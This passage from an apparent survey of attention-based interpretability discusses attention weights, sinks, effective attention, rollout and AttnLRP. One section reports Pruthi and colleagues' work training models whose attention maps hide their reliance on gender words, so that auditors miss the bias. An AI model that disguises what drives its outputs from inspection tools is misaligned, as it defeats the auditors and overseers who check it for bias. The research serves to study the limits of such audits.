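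In one negative film review, the model's attention fell on "waste". The search found weights that fell on "was" instead and gave the same prediction of 0.01, while randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, the search often found such weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In the diabetes data, however, moving the weights did change the prediction when a note indicated that the patient was diabetic, probably because a few words in such notes are decisive. Jain and Wallace argued that if quite different weights produce the same output, nobody can say that the model reached it *because* it attended to the words the original weights emphasized.

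Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation". The existence of another one doesn't make the first false. They also thought the result was unsurprising, given how much freedom the search had. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. In a two-class model of this kind, the prediction depends on

$$\sum_t a_t c_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the weight of word $t$ and $c_t$ is the amount by which its vector would push the verdict up or down. Suppose three words have pushes of 4, 1 and −2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The first map singles out the middle word and the second ignores it. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so 178 weights can vary independently, and holding the prediction fixed removes only one of those freedoms.

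Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated the point. They agreed that several plausible explanations might exist, but thought a model should highlight all of them in that case. They also acknowledged that some readers would accept a sufficient explanation.

The reply is logically right. If two witnesses each give enough evidence to convict, a jury may still have convicted on the word of the first. But the reply fits the film review less well, because "was" isn't a second reason to dislike a film. The LSTM had probably already carried information about the negative verdict into the vector at "was", so both sets of weights picked out the same evidence at different positions. In that case the maps aren't rival explanations, and neither shows which words mattered. Jain and Wallace's practical warning still holds, although their argument from non-uniqueness doesn't establish it.

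Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them and adjusted them separately for every text. No trained model had produced those weights, and perhaps none could. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the weights might be unlikely for the attention layer as trained.

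### Baselines and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTMs with every word given the same weight to find out which datasets could test the question. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On diabetes, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. On business and world news, they lowered it only from 0.964 to 0.960. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they wrote, and they dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests. The baseline supports attention's defenders, because a failure on a task that doesn't need attention is weak evidence about tasks that do. It also means that some heatmaps in circulation probably came from attention layers that contributed almost nothing to performance.

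They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting values to see how much attention maps vary without deliberate manipulation. The maps hardly changed for short film reviews but changed a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could also change the weights for those patients.

Then they built the adversary that they thought the argument required. It was a complete model, trained to match an ordinary model's predictions while keeping its attention far away, by minimising

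$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{adv}},\hat y_{\text{base}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{adv}}\,\Vert\, a_{\text{base}}).$$

TVD is the distance between predictions that Jain and Wallace had limited to $\varepsilon$, KL is another measure of the difference between distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts. This adversary uses one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't optimize the attention weights separately for each text.

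Wiegreffe and Pinter still found adversaries on all four remaining datasets whose attention was at least 0.4 JSD from the original and whose F1 was about the same as an ordinary model's. On IMDb, the divergence reached 0.615 out of a possible 0.69 with little loss in F1, which was 0.905. A similar divergence on diabetes, the dataset where attention had helped most, cut F1 to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. They found attention easier to manipulate than they would have liked, but harder than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

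In their last test, they checked whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They made a simple network, which sees each word without its context, combine the words using weights from elsewhere.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
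| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with any it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. On both sets of film reviews, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The anaemia data were the exception, partly because the adversary had stayed closer to the original there.

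This is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention weight on informative words. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a word can be informative about the task without being what a particular model relied on. The IMDb adversary shows this gap, since it classified reviews as well as the original model did even though its weights are a poor guide to the words that matter in a review.

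Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted much of this. They wrote that adversarial attention does exist for some tasks, as Jain and Wallace had supposed, and that this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They defended attention maps mainly as plausible explanations, which need not be unique and should be tested by asking people. The two papers are compatible on this view, because Jain and Wallace were asking a stricter question, which inputs were responsible for an output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that testing alternative weights made sense for that question.

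### Maps trained to mislead

An auditor who checks a model for bias needs more than plausibility. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide their reliance on chosen words. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$-\lambda\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}a_t\Bigr),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of words the model isn't supposed to use. The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

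In one task, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the models to use gender. In another, the models identified a person's gender from a biography, where pronouns reveal the answer. For a third, the researchers attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to a film review and made the review the forbidden text, so a model that really ignored it could only guess.

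| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary accuracy (attention on those words) | Accuracy after the penalty (attention on those words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (almost 0%) |
| Film review, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.7% (under 0.01%) |

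Apart from the LSTM on film reviews, these models kept their accuracy while placing almost no visible attention on the words they depended on. The BERT figures are for whichever head gave the forbidden words the most attention, so inspecting the heads one by one wouldn't have exposed the trick.

Three graduate students then looked at attention maps from the occupation LSTMs, 50 for each kind of model, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with penalised attention, although the penalised model was about as accurate and also relied on gender. They also rated how well the maps captured what drove the predictions, giving the ordinary maps 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised maps 2.67. Maps from an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind also hid the gender words but scored 1.00, because they tended to put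 all their weight on one uninformative word. The students agreed almost perfectly, though there were only three of them.

Pruthi and colleagues found out how the models used the pronouns while giving them so little attention. After training, they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The LSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of biographies, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A model without such connections fell to about 50%. It had learned to make the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny attention weight produced a large contribution. The LSTM result supports the suspicion about "was" in Jain and Wallace's film review.

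The experiment meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for a trained model that produces the misleading weights. It also shows that low attention doesn't prove a model ignored something, at least when whoever trained the model had a reason to hide that the model used it. It doesn't show that ordinary models' attention maps are misleading, because nobody trains ordinary models with this penalty.

### Single texts and pairs of texts

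Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to reconcile the two sides by comparing tasks. In a classifier that reads one text, the attention layer compares every word of every text with the same learned vector. They argue that the layer acts as a gate, which lets more or less of each word through, so its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. But when the input is a pair of texts, such as a passage and a question, the weights on the first depend on the second.

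Training with equal weights lowered the accuracy of the single-text LSTMs by 0.1 to 1.0 points. It lowered the natural language inference model's accuracy by 41.8 points and a translation model's BLEU score from 31.3 to 20.9. The researchers also shuffled the weights of trained models. Predictions stayed correct for 84% of the film reviews they sampled but only 24% of the questions, although people had found the original weights sensible for both.

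These drops are less informative than they look. In the inference model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy fell to about 34%, roughly what guessing among three answers would give. This shows that the model needs the attention layer, but not that the largest weights mark the words that decided the answer. Jain and Wallace's correlations were just as weak on pairs of texts as on single ones, and absent on one question-answering task. The single-text rule also has exceptions, as the diabetes results show. A gate can still be informative, since a word's vector contributes nothing directly if the gate keeps it out.

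### What carries over to generative transformers

The claim that attention hardly matters to the output doesn't carry over from recurrent classifiers to transformers, which have no recurrent connections to move information between words before attention begins. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and a translation transformer, performance dropped substantially on every kind of task, including those with a single input text. The gate argument doesn't apply to transformers because each token supplies its own query. Jain and Wallace's correlation figures don't transfer either, since they come from models with one attention map per text, while transformers have many heads across many layers.

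The problem of blended vectors does carry over to transformers, since their earlier attention layers blend tokens' information as recurrence did in an LSTM. A long vector can also make up for a small weight, as it did in Pruthi and colleagues' simple model. Different weights can give the same output in a transformer head whenever the changes cancel in the weighted sum of value vectors. The BERT results suggest that someone could also train a modern model to produce misleading attention weights, although Pruthi and colleagues restricted which tokens could attend to which and tested only classification.

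Bibal and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2022, and it remains unresolved. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which highlights the sentences of a legal case that point to a statute, still relies on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention need only be one explanation among several. But it also checks whether removing the most attended sentences changes the predictions.

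Work on generative models tends to be more cautious about treating attention as explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies what happens when a language model is told not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model disobeyed and 0.012 if it complied. The paper treats attention as a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model uses. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a small experiment, the inserted text that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. Both papers averaged over heads, so their results are evidence against reading a model's overall attention as an explanation, but they don't rule out a few heads whose weights differed between outcomes.

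## Why a large weight can have little influence

A word can receive most of a head's attention and still have almost no effect on the model's output. The 2019 experiments measured this mismatch, and later work on transformers traced it to particular parts of the computation, including the value vectors, whose lengths an attention map doesn't show.

### Short value vectors

The three-token example with invented numbers showed that a short value vector can offset a large weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, checked how far this happens in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Instead of the weight $a_{ij}$ alone, they measured the length of what each token contributes,

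$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O,$$

where $b_V$ is a constant that the head adds to every value vector.

In an average head, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x_j)$ was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The lengths of the vectors entering the heads varied by only about 12%, so most of the spread came from the heads' matrices.

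Kobayashi and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between these lengths and the attention weights. A value of −1 would mean that tokens with larger weights always had shorter vectors.

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and length of $f(x_j)$ |
|---|---|
| Marker that separates stretches of text | −0.69 |
| Marker that opens the input | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

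The first row helps explain why so much of BERT's attention goes to the separator. Clark and colleagues had suspected that heads attend to it when their function doesn't apply. The vector lengths support this suspicion, because the separator's vectors are short enough to offset most of its large weights.

Such cancelling hardly occurs for ordinary words. A 22% spread in vector length could change which of two words has more influence if their weights are 0.20 and 0.18, but rarely if they are 0.5 and 0.1. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words in a way that its attention maps don't show.

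Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether contributions match words better than weights do. In a German–English translation model, they matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, using contributions cut the alignment error from 29.8% to 25.0%, averaged over five training runs. Two programs built for the task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The best layer was also the one with the largest average contributions, so a researcher could have chosen it without seeing the correct answers. Most layers matched words poorly to begin with, and averaged over all layers, correcting for length only cut the error from 68.5% to 60.4%.

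### Attention sinks

In language models that write from left to right, the first token usually has the same role as the separator in BERT. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that a conventional model gave its first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks also appear in vision models and in models that combine text with images.

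The usual explanation, given for example in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), is that a head's softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream. To add almost nothing, it needs to put nearly all its weight on a token with a very short value vector.

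Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks leave softmax attention no other option. In his task, a trigger token appears at a random position. There, the model must output the average of the tokens up to that point, leaving out the marker that begins the text. Everywhere else, it must output zero. The argument for a one-layer model goes as follows:

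1. Suppose that at some position without the trigger, the head puts a substantial share of its weight on content tokens.
2. The output there must be zero, so those tokens' value vectors must be close to zero.
3. At the trigger, the same tokens must supply the average, so their value vectors can't be close to zero.
4. The head must therefore put nearly all its weight on the beginning marker whenever the trigger is absent.

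With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink, at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also shows that a different kind of attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't make the weights add up to 1, can solve the task without giving the marker any weight. Small models he trained on the task behaved as the theorems predict.

Earlier researchers had found heads in large models that seem to work this way. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. Another, in Llama 2-7B, has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. For either head, an attention map dominated by the first token means the head is inactive. The theorem doesn't prove that every sink in a large model has this cause.

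The attention mask helps explain why the first token in particular becomes a sink. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never updates it with information from other tokens. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace sinks to a difference in variance. Later positions mix several value vectors, which tends to average out their differences, but the first position has nothing to mix. A few neurons in the feed-forward networks then greatly amplify the resulting difference in variance. Li and colleagues could create a sink at any position by changing the attention mask or increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector. Their account of why a particular token becomes a sink is compatible with Ran-Milo's account of why a head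 needs one.

Some researchers argue that sinks do hold useful content. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which sinks carry global information that affects the output. A sink that forms later in the text, or on part of an image, could carry such information, but the first token in a left-to-right text model can't hold information about the text that follows it.

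Removing even an empty sink can greatly affect a model. In an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a model processing a continuous stream of text broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of its memory. A simple explanation is that softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1. If a head gives the first token 83% of its attention and that token disappears, every other weight becomes about 5.9 times larger, and a head that should have been inactive starts moving information. A deletion test would therefore rate the first token as very important, even if it had contributed almost nothing itself.

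Sinks also distort averages over heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance, averaging over all layers and heads. Attention declined and then levelled off, but jumped at exactly 100 tokens. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, attention at 100 tokens was 3.7 times its level at five tokens. Their sampling had made the 100-token distance coincide with the first token, so they excluded that distance from the analysis.

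Qiu and colleagues removed sinks by giving each head another way to switch off. In the simplest version, the head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$g_i \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad g_i=\sigma(x_i\cdot w),$$

where $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. When $g_i$ is near 0, the head adds almost nothing wherever its attention goes. With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in the layer that had given it 83%, the share fell to 4%. Gating also improved the models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.79.

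Gated maps contain less meaningless attention, but they are still incomplete explanations. A head can give a relevant-looking word a weight of 0.9 while the head's gate is almost closed, so anyone reading the map also needs the gate's value.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace found very different weights that left a classifier's prediction almost unchanged. In transformers, different weights can leave a head's entire output vector unchanged, so the difference has no effect on later parts of the model. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the weights can vary without changing that output.

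Suppose a head can attend to $n$ tokens and its value vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ each contain $d$ numbers. Add $\delta_j$ to the weight of each token. The output stays the same and the weights still add up to 1 if

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^n \delta_j = 0 .$$

The first condition consists of $d$ equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the second adds one more. With $n$ unknowns and $d+1$ linear equations, the solutions form a space of at least $n-d-1$ dimensions. For 512 tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers, that is at least 447 dimensions.

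Attention weights can change without changing the head's output even though they can't be negative. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change of this kind keeps them all positive. The smallest weights limit how large the change can be. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the other weights can't decrease much, and Brunner and colleagues note that in the extreme case there may be no alternative set of weights. The result therefore matters least for sharply focused heads, such as an induction head with a clear match.

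Suppose three tokens have value vectors that are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an output of $0.5-0.2=0.3$, and weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give the same output, $0.6-0.3=0.3$. The middle token has three times as much weight in the first map as in the second, but it adds nothing to either output because its value is zero.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that an alternative table of attention weights counts only if the head's queries and keys could produce it. If each query and key has, say, 64 numbers, the head's table of scores has rank at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 rows. An arbitrary table of weights usually needs scores of higher rank. To test this, they trained a classifier on film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative tables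 for each of a sample of reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long. The head couldn't have produced any of these tables.

Brunner and colleagues overlooked this restriction, but the test by Bhardwaj and colleagues doesn't prove that the weights are unique. They generated the alternatives at random, and random tables nearly always have the highest possible rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that suitable alternatives may exist.

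Their test also let the alternatives use new keys. If the keys stay as the model computed them, the head can change its weights at a position only by changing the query. The query has 64 numbers to vary, and 64 output numbers must stay fixed, which generally leaves no continuous range of alternatives. Someone who edits the weights directly has the freedom that Brunner and colleagues found, but the head has much less.

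### Removing the part that cancels

Even if a head couldn't have produced the alternatives, part of its attention map may have no effect on its output. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing that part and called the remainder effective attention. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) explains how to compute it. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds every direction in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Subtracting the map's component in those directions leaves effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights become 0.15, 0 and −0.15.

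Sun and Marasović applied effective attention to BERT after training it on five language tasks. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of attention maps with vertical stripes fell from 27.9% to 11.5%. These stripes appear when many words attend to the same token, usually a special marker. The share of maps with blocks of attention within a sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. On most tasks, punctuation and the separator lost much of their weight, while nouns and verbs gained weight. The marker that opens the input kept its weight, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The two methods differ because effective attention removes only what cancels exactly. With 64 or fewer tokens, it is normally identical to ordinary attention, however short some of the value vectors are.

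Effective attention, which Sun and Marasović recommend because it contains only what affects the output, can misrepresent what individual tokens contribute. In the example, the third token has a weight of 0.2 and a value of −1, so it lowers the output by 0.2. Its effective weight is −0.15, which multiplied by −1 gives a contribution of +0.15. The total is still right, but the token's contribution has the wrong sign. Kobayashi and colleagues' approach is a more direct way to find what a token contributed, because it uses the weight that the head actually applied.

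The negative numbers are also hard to interpret as shares of attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a version whose weights still add up to 1. They claim to prove that none can be negative, but this is false. With the same values of 1, 0 and −1, their method turns weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

### Positions that mix several tokens

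All these corrections describe what one position contributes to another, but not what information the contributing position contains. After a few layers, that position contains a mixture of information from many tokens, as "Tower" does in the Eiffel Tower prompt.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how quickly this mixing happens in BERT. They calculated how strongly a tiny change in each input token would affect the vector at a given position, then converted the results into shares totaling 100%. They used 408 inputs averaging 58 tokens.

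| After layer | Median share from the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, nearly nine tenths of a typical position's sensitivity was to other tokens. The position's label is still meaningful, because the original token's share was well above the roughly 1.7% that each of the 58 tokens would have if all shares were equal. Nearby words also contributed more than distant ones.

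The original word is also easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn final-layer vectors back into input vectors, then looked for the closest token in the same input. They found the right token 93% of the time. Choosing among a few dozen tokens is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary, but the result shows that a position can keep its word's identity while gathering a lot of information from elsewhere. An attention map doesn't show whether a head copies the word's identity or the information gathered from elsewhere. Attention rollout, which combines maps across layers, is one attempt to deal with this mixing.

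### Work spread over several heads

A single head's map may also show only part of an operation. If two heads move information from the same token and write it in opposite directions, both maps show a strong link even though the model receives almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues handle this within a layer by adding the heads' contributions before measuring the length,

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j)\Bigr\rVert .$$

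This gives the combined amount that moves between two positions but doesn't separate the operations the heads may be carrying out together.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such operations in an 18-layer model. They trained a multitoken transcoder, a replacement for an attention layer that describes what the layer does with 100,000 learned features. Each feature could use a weighted combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked words that seemed unrelated.

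Some of the unrestricted features combined heads to add information from the current token and subtract information from the previous one. No single head's map could show this, because attention weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that some operations span layers. Describing the value vectors of two layers together took about half as many active features as describing each layer separately. They present these results as preliminary. The poor results with one head per feature could also partly reflect how well the replacement trained under that restriction.

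### What calculation can correct

Multiplying each weight by its transformed value vector, and by the gate if there is one, gives what the token contributes through that head. This corrects exactly for value-vector length and exposes most sinks, since their contributions are small. The part of the weights that cancels can also be removed, but the remaining numbers no longer describe what each token contributed.

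Mixing across layers is harder to correct because feed-forward networks transform the information between attention layers. Their effect depends on the whole vector, so dividing it among the original tokens requires an approximation. Operations spread over several heads have no exact correction either. Adding up the heads gives the total moved between two positions, but separating the operations requires a learned description like Jermyn and colleagues', and researchers then have to measure its errors.

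## Explaining attention by taking it apart

An attention map doesn't show which tokens' information a head picked up or why the head attended where it did. On one view, attention weights therefore need to be explained before they can serve as an explanation. Researchers first tried to trace the information to its source tokens by undoing the mixing of tokens across layers. Most of the work on why heads attend where they do dates from 2025 and 2026.

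### Combining weights across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace a position in a late layer back to the input tokens. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves along a link. Since a layer adds its output to the existing vector, a position also keeps its own information, and rollout assumes an even split between the two:

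$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)} .$$

Here $W^{(\ell)}$ is layer $\ell$'s attention matrix, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the matrix in which every position attends only to itself. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each path from a late position to an input token, then adds up the products.

This example uses invented weights for a two-layer model and a text containing "Marie Tobler" and a later "Marie". In the first layer, "Tobler" gives 0.8 of its attention to the first "Marie" and 0.2 to itself, while the later "Marie" attends only to itself. In the second layer, the later "Marie" gives 0.9 to "Tobler" and 0.1 to itself. The adjustment halves the first-layer weight from "Tobler" to the first "Marie" to 0.4 and the second-layer weight from the later "Marie" to "Tobler" to 0.45. The combined weight from the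 later "Marie" to the first is therefore $0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.18$.

| Token | Second-layer attention weight | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Marie" | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| "Tobler" | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Later "Marie" | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Attention flow, the other method, treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow between a position and each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, which gives the first "Marie" 0.40. The method scores each token separately, so the last column adds up to more than 1. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its experiments for that reason.

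In a small model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, rollout and flow matched the effect of blanking out each word much better than raw final-layer weights did. The improvement was slight in a sentiment classifier based on a compact version of BERT, where the final layer's rank correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores the lengths and directions of value vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. It also averages across heads, which hides the differences between them. It gives the same scores whichever output word one wants to explain. In models that write from left to right, both methods also favour early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this and caution that the methods rest on many simplifying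 assumptions. Researchers still use rollout with that caution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "information flow" as what the rollout calculation encodes, not how the model's internal vectors evolve.

One argument for attention flow is a proof, cited in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025), that its scores are Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff among players according to each one's average contribution. The proof also shows that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values. But the payoff here is the flow through the attention graph, not the model's output. As Eggen and colleagues point out about their own method, Shapley values computed for a substitute game describe the model only as well as the substitute does.

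In an induction head, the first "Marie" also helps determine where the head attends, but no correction to the weights would show this. Rollout gives that "Marie" a score of 0.18 for information it might have passed on, and would give it the same score if the head had attended to "Tobler" for an unrelated reason.

### Tracing an output back through softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the logit of a chosen output token. It treats that logit as the total relevance and divides it at each layer among the activations that produced it, keeping the total constant as far as possible. Every input token receives a positive or negative score. The calculation includes most of what rollout leaves out because it passes through the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

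An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the two factors. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, the weight and the value each get 1. AttnLRP then passes the value's share back to the content of the attended position, and the weight's share back through the softmax to the query and keys. An earlier method by Ali and colleagues treated the weights as constants, so it assigned no relevance to the query-key computation.

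To pass relevance through softmax, AttnLRP approximates the function by a straight line around its current input. If $s_j$ is a score, $a_j$ the attention weight it produces and $R_j$ the relevance that reached that weight, the score receives

$$s_j\Bigl(R_j - a_j\sum_m R_m\Bigr).$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a relevance of 1 has arrived at the first weight. The scores then receive about 0.67, −0.24 and 0. The second is negative because raising that token's score would lower the first token's weight. These values sum to only 0.43, and a constant term receives the rest of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant by noting that softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all scores are zero, so part of each weight doesn't come from the scores. Earlier methods that assigned all the relevance to the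 scores could become numerically unstable.

The division among scores is partly arbitrary, though. Raising all three scores by 1 would not change the attention weights, but it would change the relevances to 1.00, −0.49 and −0.09.

AttnLRP did better than rollout in the researchers' deletion tests, and it needs one backward pass, whereas deletion needs a run of the model for each token. It also scores internal neurons. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic", AttnLRP picked out a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. The researchers then switched that neuron off and strongly activated one associated with sweets, and the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

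AttnLRP assigns relevance scores to a head's query and keys. These scores can show that the match between two positions mattered, but not whether the match was based on a name, a grammatical role or a topic.

### Why circuit tracing froze attention

To name the properties involved, researchers usually train a second network to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, then label each feature by the texts that activate it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models at Anthropic. They replaced the feed-forward networks with such features and drew attribution graphs, which show, for a given prompt, how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output.

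To draw the graphs, they froze the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done in their thought experiment. This makes the influence of one feature on the next linear, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. However, because the weights are frozen, the graphs show what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

For some prompts this drawback was too serious. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, supplied "Sally" when a text that mentioned visiting Aunt Sally broke off after a second "Aunt". The graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but left out the "Aunt" before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in the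 many cases where the interesting part is why the model attends where it does.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

A head's score is a dot product of two vectors, each a linear function of the residual stream at one position. If the residual stream at position $i$ is a sum of features $f_a$ with strengths $z_a$, and at position $j$ a sum of features $f_b$ with strengths $z'_b$, the score can be multiplied out like a product of two brackets:

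$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt d} = \sum_{a,b} z_a z'_b\,\frac{(f_a W_Q)\cdot(f_b W_K)}{\sqrt d} \;+\; \text{remaining terms}.$$

The remaining terms involve a constant vector that the dictionary adds everywhere and the error, which is whatever the features fail to capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the fraction depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary. Apart from an approximation for the model's normalising step, the fraction is the same for every text, and only the strengths change.

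This small example uses invented numbers for the Aunt Sally prompt. The query comes from the second "Aunt" and the key from "Sally".

| Query feature (strength) | Key feature (strength) | Interaction | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current word is "Aunt" (2) | Previous word was "Aunt" (3) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Current word is "Aunt" (2) | First name (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sadness (1) | Previous word was "Aunt" (3) | 0 | 0 |
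| Sadness (1) | First name (1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The score for "Sally" is 6.5. If the only other token scores 5, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.82. Without the feature that records the previous word, the score falls to 0.5 and the weight to 0.01. The table therefore shows why the model attends to "Sally" and what should happen if someone removes the feature.

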